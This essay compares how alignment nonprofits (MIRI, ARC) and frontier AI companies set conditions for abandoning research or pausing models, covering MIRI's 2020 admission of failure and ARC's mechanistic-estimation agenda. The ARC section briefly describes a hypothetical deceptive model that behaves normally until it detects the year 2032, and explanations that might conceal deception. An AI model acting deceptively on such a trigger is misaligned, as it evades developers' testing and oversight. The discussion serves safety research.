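# Commitments to abandon an approach: alignment nonprofits and frontier AI companies compared

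## What counts as a commitment to abandon an approach

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check their work. Much of this research happens at nonprofits and frontier AI companies. Grants and donations fund the nonprofits, which mostly produce ideas, experiments and tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has worked on the problem since the 2000s. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works mainly on theory. Frontier AI companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models, sell access to them, and run their own alignment teams.

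Some alignment nonprofits and some frontier AI companies have written down in advance what would make them stop. Nonprofits that do this usually use a research agenda, a document setting out which alignment problems a group will work on, how, and why that should help. Companies use a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities of their models to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security and restricting and monitoring use if a model can help novices make and use chemical or biological weapons. The level of ability that calls for the stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

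A kill criterion is a condition, stated in advance, under which an organisation says it will give up an approach or stop an activity. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, popularised the phrase. Her example in Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* is a player who decides beforehand to leave the table after losing $2,000.

### Giving up a research direction, or holding back a model

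Research abandonment means giving up a line of alignment research because it is not working. A development pause means stopping or delaying the training or release of a model because the developer cannot make it safe enough. A commitment that begins "We will stop if" could be either kind, but the two require very different sacrifices.

A nonprofit that abandons a direction loses the years it has put in, some of its staff's specialised skill, some reputation and perhaps a funder's confidence. It has no customers waiting, and it isn't harmed if another group continues with the same idea. A company that pauses forgoes revenue from a model it may already have paid to train, while its competitors release theirs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's worry that a company pausing alone would fall behind and lose its ability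 to do safety research. They also relay the company's point that if crossing a threshold brings very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. A nonprofit assessing its own project has a similar incentive, but with much less money at stake.

The two conditions also have opposite triggers. A research group stops when its approach fails, while a company pauses when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, which is likely to be when the model is worth most. A pause condition is therefore harder to keep, and breaking one does not show that a company would persist with a failed research idea.

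Abandoning an approach and pausing work are both hard to define. *Cutting Your Losses*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about failing projects, counts both redirecting and abandoning a project as "de-escalation". That definition is too broad for research, because a group can redirect a programme for years without giving up its central idea. A pause is temporary, so a condition for pausing also needs a condition for starting again.

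### The six elements

A full kill criterion has six parts:

- Trigger: the state of affairs that sets the condition off.
- Measurement: the test or evidence that shows whether the trigger has occurred.
- Date: when someone has to look. For research this is usually a day in the calendar; for a model it may be a stage, such as "before release".
- Decider: the person or body that rules on the result.
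- Consequence: what stops, how completely, and what would allow it to resume.
- Exceptions: the circumstances in which the organisation may carry on anyway. An escape clause is an exception in the organisation's own wording that lets it set the condition aside, usually because a competitor has not adopted it.

Duke asks for less than this. The podcast Coaching for Leaders summarises her advice as saying that the best criteria contain "both a state and a date". That is enough for a poker player, who can count her own chips, but an organisation also has to decide who will determine whether the state has been reached, and how.

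Take an invented nonprofit that is building a lie detector for language models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model itself represents as false. It could write its condition in three ways:

1. "We will reassess this direction if progress is slow."
2. "If the detector still does not work on unfamiliar models by the end of 2028, we will move the team to other projects."
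3. "On 1 December 2028 an outside laboratory will test the detector on three models that we did not use in building it. If it catches fewer than 80 percent of false statements overall, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the chair of our board, who has no part in the project, will close it within 60 days and publish the result. If the laboratory cannot obtain three suitable models, the board may postpone the test once, by up to six months, and will announce that it has done so."

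| Element | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | "slow" progress, undefined | failure on unfamiliar models | under 80 percent caught at 5 percent false alarms |
| Measurement | none | none | outside test on three new models |
| Date | none | end of 2028 | 1 December 2028 |
| Decider | none beyond "we" | none beyond "we" | chair of the board |
| Consequence | a reassessment | team moves to other work | closure within 60 days, result published |
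| Exceptions | not stated | not stated | one postponement, six months at most |

Version 1 is nearly impossible to break, because a team that discusses the matter for one afternoon and carries on has kept the commitment. Version 2 can be broken, but whether a team has broken it is open to argument, because a detector that works on one unfamiliar model in three will look promising to the people who built it. Version 2 also doesn't mention exceptions, so a reader can't tell whether there are none or nobody thought about them. Version 3 leaves much less to argue about, but it may still be a bad rule, because 80 percent is an arbitrary threshold and a detector at 78 percent might be well worth another year of work.

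The same elements apply to a development pause, though less neatly. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) gives a detailed example. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of succeeding in an attempt to produce a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Under the commitment, a developer without adequate safeguards should not deploy or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

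The main weakness is in measuring whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would have volunteers make and release a weapon, so developers use easier proxies instead, most often questions about chemistry and biology. They can leave a safety margin by acting when a model seems close to the trigger. Karnofsky's condition has no calendar date, since nobody knows when such a model will arrive. It also doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met; he discusses boards and outside auditors separately, under enforcement. He suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that applies if a less careful developer is about to build something more capable.

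### Commitments and three things that resemble them

Research agendas and safety frameworks contain many sentences that look like kill criteria and are something else. The team with the lie detector might write any of these:

- a commitment: "We will close the project if the detector fails the test."
- a forecast that failure will become visible: "If this idea is wrong, we should know within two years."
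- a list of assumptions: "The method works only if models represent truth and falsehood in a consistent way."
- an admission of failure, made afterwards: "We tried this for four years and it did not work."

Unlike a forecast or an assumption, a commitment is something the team can break. Here, the team would break it by carrying on after a failed test. The forecast would be false if the evidence were still unclear after two years, but the team hasn't said what it would do in either case. An assumption can also prove false without anyone having promised to act on it. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists such assumptions for many lines of work. For the most common one, which repeatedly adjusts models based on their outputs, one assumption is that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. If that proved wrong, the approach would be in trouble, but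 every laboratory using it would be free to continue.

Admissions of failure, such as MIRI's in 2020, are better evidence of a group's character than promises are, because the group has already accepted the consequences. But they are poor evidence about the rules groups use to decide when to stop, because an outsider cannot tell what result would have persuaded the group to stop sooner, or how many other groups with equally bad results kept going and published nothing.

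The line between a commitment and a mere intention is harder to draw. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic of Anthropic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost every voluntary policy and most clinical trial plans, which are routinely amended. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, reports that investigators modify the protocol after ethics approval in 34 to 59 percent of trials. It recommends that the protocol name who may amend it, that an independent party such as the ethics committee review substantive changes, and that the trial report disclose them. It also warns of bias when investigators make changes in light of the trial's own data. The critic's argument is strongest when all these safeguards are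 missing and the people bound by a condition can rewrite it alone after seeing the result.

### Why people fix stopping rules in advance

People who have put money, time or effort into a course of action tend to persist with it after bad news, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards carrying on. The researchers tried five remedies. Better information did little, and so did asking the executives to write their own stopping rule at launch. The two remedies that worked best were committing the executives to a rule somebody else had determined and bringing in a new person to make the decision. Bringing in a new person did marginally better,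 but neither remedy removed the bias entirely.

The finding about self-written rules is awkward for alignment organisations, which nearly always write their own. It is also contested: *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that setting minimum targets, with a change of policy if a project misses them, was among the three most effective remedies it compared. Boulding and his colleagues attributed their different result to the difficulty of writing an accurate rule in a complex situation. If they are right, self-written rules should work worst where nobody knows what normal progress looks like, which is arguably the case in alignment research. However, these experiments were about business decisions, and how far their results apply to a research programme is a guess.

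Clinical trials have the most developed practice of setting stopping rules in advance. A futility rule lets investigators end a trial early when the data so far suggest that it will not find an important benefit, which saves money and spares patients a useless treatment. One of the SPIRIT guideline's examples is a trial in Kenya of a spatial repellent against malaria. The investigators planned a single interim look after 528 events, half of the information they expected to collect. If the one-sided p-value was above 0.345, the study "may stop for futility", and the sponsor would decide. The plan specifies exactly what is measured, when, what result triggers the rule and who decides. But the investigators chose a non-binding rule, which they could overrule without raising the risk of a false positive. Statisticians often advise making futility rules non-binding, according to *The adaptive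 designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline.

Actual trials are often less clear-cut. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) examined 52 trials that investigators had ended for futility. In 58 percent, the investigators had not set a formal stopping rule beforehand, and 29 percent of the reports did not state who decided to stop.

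The survey also shows that even a precise stopping rule depends on an assumption about the remaining data. The usual measure of futility is conditional power, the probability that the trial will reach a statistically significant result if it runs to the end, and a common threshold for stopping is 10 to 15 percent. For example, a trial designed with 90 percent power and a two-sided 5 percent significance level might have a weak positive result halfway through (a test statistic of 0.5). If the remaining data follow the trend so far, the formula that Walter and colleagues use gives a conditional power of about 4 percent, which is below the threshold. If they instead reflect the effect the investigators originally hoped for, it gives about 51 percent, which is well above it. The survey team calculated conditional power for 25 real trials and found that 23 fell below 15 percent assuming the current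 trend, but only 8 did assuming the original hoped-for effect. An alignment group with two disappointing years behind it has to choose between the same assumptions, usually without a formula that makes the choice explicit.

### What rigid rules cost

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) makes the fullest case against binding rules. Karnofsky by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its safety framework. He calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because they make it harder to do the wrong thing later if their writers foresee the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they don't. He argues that a bad rule diverts safety staff from more urgent work, tempts people to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and makes people resent safety measures in general. He also thinks that single thresholds suit the evidence poorly, because a company may spend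 a long period unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high.

Karnofsky is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and was defending a change he had pushed for. His argument is still a serious one, and it applies more strongly to development pauses than to research. A company that writes a pause condition years ahead has to guess what its rivals will do, what governments will require and what tests will be able to show. A nonprofit that sets a two-year test for its own lie detector has far less to guess. Russell reports in *'Goals Should Come With a Warning'* that Duke recommends re-evaluating kill criteria as the world changes. But revision usually returns the decision to the people who started the project, and in the experiments with executives, the better remedies took it away from them.

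## MIRI: a research programme declared a failure in 2020

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI was abandoning a line of research. It sold no AI products and had no frontier model to hold back.

### What MIRI began in 2017

Before 2017, MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how a system can reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

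By early 2017, senior staff at MIRI had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), an April post, that it would spend the year exploring new directions alongside the old ones.

Soares (2018) outlined these directions in *2018 Update*. Developers normally train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are capable but very hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a different foundation that was as broadly applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct from the start. It also looked for parts of thinking that could be made fully transparent, and ran software experiments on alignment problems. The ideas came from Soares,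 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

Soares measured success by what he called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He conceded that, for the moment, people would have to judge the results mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them. He also wrote that MIRI staff had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. Those feats might have served as a measure of MIRI's progress, but he did not list them.

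MIRI kept the technical content private. It first planned to do so at least through late 2017, because publication might help somebody build AGI sooner and because researchers could concentrate better if they did not have to weigh that risk for every new result. By November 2018, most of MIRI's research fell under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", which kept results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares acknowledged that, among other drawbacks, MIRI would get less feedback from outside scientists and prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. He expected both of these drawbacks to affect MIRI in full.

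### No stated condition for failure

In its strategy posts of April 2017 and November 2018, and its fundraising posts of December 2017 and December 2019, MIRI did not name any result that would lead it to end the programme. The closest it came was a plan to reassess in autumn 2017 how much effort to put into the exploratory work "based on how projects are progressing", but it did not define progress. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), published that December, does not report the outcome of this review. It includes a plan to hire about ten more research staff over two years, and a footnote warning that with experiments "most things tried don't work", but the warning did not commit MIRI to any action.

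MIRI did grade some of its other research in public. Each year Soares predicted how much progress it would make in several areas, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and MIRI later published scores beside the predictions. For 2017 he predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. MIRI gave that area a 4 in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). MIRI was therefore willing to publish predictions that had turned out wrong. However, its own researchers did the scoring, no score had any consequence, and the scores left out research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, such as the new programme.

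MIRI's leaders publicly expressed high expectations for the research. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later, in MIRI's (2019) fundraising post, he reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He felt a little less confused every week and expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon", though he was disappointed not to have them already. He added that sizeable results in this kind of research are often years apart.

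That last remark is probably true, and it shows why the programme needed a stopping condition set in advance. Long stretches without results are normal both in good basic research and in research that is going nowhere. MIRI responded to the slow year by planning to grow. It was about to have 20 research staff and expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. The executives in Boulding's experiments also carried on after bad news, but the head of a sound long-term programme would do the same.

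### The admission of December 2020

MIRI's (2020) year-end strategy update, published twelve months later, reported "limited progress" on the new directions. Soares explained that the project had largely failed in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it" to keep their main efforts there. This was partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they believed alignment to be. They thought it was better to give up and look for something with a real chance of success.

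He did not know why it had failed. He listed three possibilities: MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Many at MIRI, Soares included, still had some hope in the theory.

MIRI therefore dropped its main programme but continued its alignment research. Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the programme. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the decision more mildly as "scaling back". Work also continued on agent foundations, an older line of research that included what MIRI's researchers considered their most interesting public work that year. This was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when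 the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered.

### MIRI's finances at the time

MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, according to its later figure, up from roughly $1.9 million in 2017. This was its highest spending for any year from 2019 to 2024. It had planned to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million, with $6.8 million as its best guess, and in December it expected a total slightly above $7.4 million. It attributed the excess over its best guess largely to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. MIRI has not published how much of the growth from 2017 to 2020 went to the failed programme, but it described the programme as its largest focus over those years.

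MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists MIRI's policy of keeping research private among eight possible explanations. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other places to give.

One large funder more than made up the difference. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Together with an earlier award, it would cover roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The grant was for general support, so it did not depend on any one line of research, and it was not a judgement on the private programme. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that when it first funded MIRI in 2016, it had strong reservations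 about the research agenda and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee's combined judgements set the size of the 2020 grant.

MIRI's finances were fairly secure when it admitted the failure. It listed about $6.4 million in support for 2020, which was less than it spent, but it had begun the year with enough reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years, and Open Philanthropy's funding ran through 2021. It chose not to hold a winter fundraiser, saying it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

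Five months later, MIRI received far more. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The gifts show that a public failure need not drive away a nonprofit's wealthiest supporters. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the donors were rewarding MIRI's honesty, because both had given before and MIRI has observed that donors with cryptocurrency wealth tend to give more in boom years.

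### From alignment research to policy

MIRI found no research plan to replace the one it had dropped. During 2021 and 2022 it looked for better ideas, debated with other alignment researchers, and supported agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale.

At the start of 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a change of strategy that had begun the year before. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research, though he expected research to rank below policy and communication. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, and in 2023 politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than those leaders had expected. One colleague dissented in the same announcement, arguing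 that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium and long term.

This retreat, though still incomplete, was larger than the one in 2020 because MIRI had lost confidence in the whole field's progress, not only in its own programme. Vermeer (2024) wrote in *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The retreat also reversed MIRI's earlier view of its own strengths, since Soares had insisted in 2018 that MIRI's job was research and that outreach was better left to others.

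The new work is now most of what MIRI does. A fundraising post by MIRI (2025) describes a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that works on how governments could stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller, in 2025. That November, the MIRI Technical Governance Team released an example international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

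Donors have backed the change, after a slow start. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and sought $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years, but raised $3.4 million. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it had since received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and that its reserves had roughly tripled.

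The 2025 post contains no condition for giving up the new strategy either. MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and that it wanted to hire someone to measure which messages work. Those measurements would help MIRI choose between messages, but a donor still wouldn't know what MIRI would do if, for example, several more years passed without any government moving towards a halt.

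### The episode scored on the six elements

| Element | Stated in the 2017–2019 posts | What happened in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | none | two leaders no longer had enough hope |
| Measurement | none for the private work | the leaders' own judgement of its pace |
| Date | one review, in autumn 2017 | the decision came with the year-end update |
| Decider | none named for this decision | Soares and Yudkowsky, in effect |
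| Consequence | none | leaders shifted their effort; some staff left |
| Exceptions | none | some staff kept trying to rescue the work |

The middle column is nearly empty, so MIRI had no kill criterion to follow in 2020. The right-hand column is much fuller. Its strongest entry is the consequence, because people changed what they worked on and MIRI said so publicly.

The trigger is the weakest entry. "Sufficient hope" is a state of mind that only the two people concerned could report on. It also depended on how soon they expected AGI. If they had expected it in 2070, the same results at the same pace might have justified another ten years of work. Predicting when MIRI would stop therefore required knowing its leaders' timelines as well as its results, and MIRI published neither in enough detail.

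### How much credit the admission deserves

The admission was arguably unusually candid. Since the research was private, no outsider could have contradicted another report of steady progress, and MIRI could have let the programme fade without comment. Instead, Soares used the word "failed" about ideas that were partly his own, listed MIRI's own mistakes first among the possible causes, and contradicted a forecast he had published only a year before. The people who had thought of the programme also ended it, which research on escalation suggests is hard to do. Honesty was easier for MIRI because it had no customers or product revenue to protect and had already secured much of its money, but it still had a reputation and future donors to lose.

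MIRI had also changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

Sceptics can point out that nobody outside MIRI could check any of it. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to an independent auditor's report on its accounts for every year from 2016, but MIRI's updates on the 2017 programme include no outside assessment of the research. Other groups therefore learned very little from the failure. Neither outside researchers nor, by his own account, Soares could tell whether the theory was wrong and should be avoided, or whether MIRI had carried it out badly and somebody else might try again.

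Donors still raise a version of this complaint. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one commenter asked MIRI to publish at least the costs, working hours and general type of any projects too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that the commenter was overestimating how much work MIRI had withheld for that reason, and that secrecy wasn't the reason MIRI didn't publish an exhaustive list of outputs and budgets.

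Another reason for scepticism is that the failure fitted what MIRI's leaders already believed. They had long argued that alignment is very hard, so although success would have been a triumph, failure could count as further evidence for their view. In the December 2020 update they remained as pessimistic as before about most other approaches, and wrote that MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. MIRI therefore gave up a programme without having to concede that a rival had been right. Its outlook has stayed bleak. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

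This objection is weaker than the one about secrecy. If alignment is very hard, one should expect to see failed programmes, and it would be odd to hold them against the people who predicted them. Soares and his colleagues had also expected this particular programme to do better than it did, and had said so when asking for money and recruits. Because the failure fits their worldview, the episode shouldn't be treated as strong evidence about alignment, but that fit is not much reason to doubt their honesty.

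The lack of an outside check is harder to excuse, because MIRI could have set a condition without revealing its ideas. In December 2019, for instance, it could have privately written down which results it expected within a year, shown the list and the later outcome to two trusted researchers under a confidentiality agreement, and published only their verdict. Soares had already raised the possibility of sharing findings with other closed safety research groups. This would have taken some time and slightly reduced secrecy. It might not have ended the programme sooner, but donors and other researchers would have known that the decision was based on more than the hope of two people.

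## The Alignment Research Center: a bet with a stated time for judging it

MIRI admitted in 2020 that its main programme had largely failed, but it had never said when it expected to know. ARC has come closer to giving a date. In the summer of 2026, Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and wrote that if its approach fails, there is a "significant probability" that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has no frontier model to hold back, so it could only abandon its research. It lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

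### What ARC is trying to build

Developers mostly learn how a model behaves by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. This works badly for rare behaviour. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, gave the example of a deceptive model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers would see nothing wrong if their tests never resembled 2032.

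ARC wants to predict such behaviour from the network's internals. It uses "mechanistic explanation" to mean an account of how a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, turn inputs into behaviour. Most interpretability researchers want people to understand parts of a network, but ARC expects its explanations to be about as large as the network and perhaps just as unreadable. A computer program would use them to answer questions such as how often the model would do something catastrophic.

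ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a simplified example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10^18, so measuring it by random testing would take roughly 10^18 tests. Someone who knew how the conditions combine could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

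ARC researcher Mike Winer described the whole plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in 2026. ARC's tools would monitor a model's training and record each piece of structure as the model acquires it. A program called an estimator would use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and the developer would train the model to lower the estimate. The tools have to monitor training because studying only the finished model would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled so thoroughly that they revealed nothing beyond the model's inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled this way.

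### The standard ARC set itself

The plan assumes that surprising behaviour always has a reason. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a phrase that Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. A standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A short calculation that treats the primes as random numbers that thin out at a known rate predicts infinitely many such pairs. If there were only finitely many, ARC would expect to find some structural reason.

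In 2025 ARC turned this belief into a standard for its own methods, the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. Given the weights and a suitable explanation, the estimator must match or beat that error in roughly the time it takes to run the network N times.

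ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, using an explanation not much longer than the network itself. Without these requirements, the explanation could simply contain the answer, which would make the principle trivial. An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a stricter "train and explain" version requires that finding it take at most about as long as training the network. That could double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

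ARC says it had no particular benchmark for judging its progress before 2025. The new standard matters for deciding when to stop because an outsider can check whether a given method beats sampling.

### An example with prime factors

Winer illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three prime factors, an odd count. If each number scores +1 when its count is even and −1 when its count is odd, an average score of zero means an exact fifty-fifty split.

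Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers chosen at random and finds 520 even counts and 480 odd ones. The scores add up to 40.

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption about the unchecked numbers | they resemble the checked ones | even and odd counts balance out |
| Estimated average score | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 | 40 ÷ 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.00000004 |
| Estimated share with an even count | 52 percent | 50.000002 percent |
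| Typical error in the average score | about 0.03 | about 0.00003, if the assumptions hold |

The mechanistic estimate assumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. The 1,000 checked numbers therefore contribute only their own scores to the estimated total. If both assumptions are right, the mechanistic estimate is typically about 1,000 times closer to the truth than the sampling estimate.

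In this case the assumptions are well supported. Mathematicians proved long ago that even and odd counts balance out in the long run. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, implies that the total score stays about as small as the assumption of independence predicts.

If the assumptions were wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong too. Suppose 52 percent of the numbers actually had an even count. Sampling would reveal this after a few thousand checks, but the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50 percent until somebody supplied the reason for the imbalance. Winer claims that such a reason would always exist and that one could give it to the estimator as advice. Training creates many such imbalances in a neural network, so for the models that matter, nearly all the difficulty is in finding the advice.

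### Results on random networks

ARC's best published result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, in which every unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and random inputs. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages, variances and covariances, followed by measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. The average at the last layer is the estimate of the network's expected output.

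Wu and colleagues proved that the method is faster than sampling in wide enough networks. For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Their method needs time proportional to n/ε², which makes it about n times faster. The proof covers polynomial activation functions (the simple operations applied between layers) and applies only when the accuracy target is fairly demanding.

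They also ran experiments on networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000, and with four layers by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They expect wider networks to restore the advantage, but do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

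The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Sampling with 5,695 random runs is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. With a similar amount of computing, the mechanistic method had a relative error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that. Computing here is measured in arithmetic operations, and ARC's current code spends most of its running time on steps that contribute few of them.

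This result is solid, but it tests only half of the agenda. A random network has learned nothing, so there is nothing to explain and the estimator can rely on its default assumptions. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. They list trained networks as a key open problem.

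In 2025 ARC reported a substantial but incomplete advance on training, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained. It also has a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo, including one with 432 parameters that picks out the second-largest number in a short list. In the discussion of his return, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He hopes eventually to explain models with trillions of parameters.

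### Earlier changes of direction

ARC has changed its approach several times without announcing that one had failed. It first became known for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its outputs do not reveal it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of a burglar who tampers with a bank's security camera. A model trained to predict the footage forecasts that everything will look fine, though at some level it knows otherwise. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

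ARC then looked for a formal language for heuristic arguments, the kind of reasoning that convinces mathematicians there are infinitely many twin primes even though no one has proved it. At another point ARC described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets its specification. By early 2025 it had made the general formal language a lower priority.

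It also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. According to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, methods that looked inside the model did better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that didn't look inside. The team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler, random networks.

Retreating to an easier problem after a poor result is often good research practice, and the theorems of 2026 suggest that this retreat was productive. ARC's ultimate aim has also stayed much the same. But the history complicates any forecast about failure, because ARC could fail at its current formulation and adopt a new one, and its researchers and critics could reasonably disagree about whether the change was progress or failure.

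### Matolcsi's obstacles and ARC's replies

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. ARC supported him in writing about the agenda's obstacles and featured his posts on its website. Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about zero and reported that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. He also warned that he had never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest vision of the plan.

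His greatest worry was about facts that a model simply learns from its data. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name exists. An explanation of the model's behavior has to take such facts as given. But if there is no limit on what it can take as given, it could also include the assumption that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which could conceal deception.

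Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC had changed its position and now required its explanations to account for everything in a purely computational setting, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. An explanation could take a fact as given only if the fact described data from the outside world, and ARC would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack". "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible method would not accept it as a basic fact.

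This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but nobody has tested it. Christiano has postponed the question of real-world data until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method for alignment would have to address that question.

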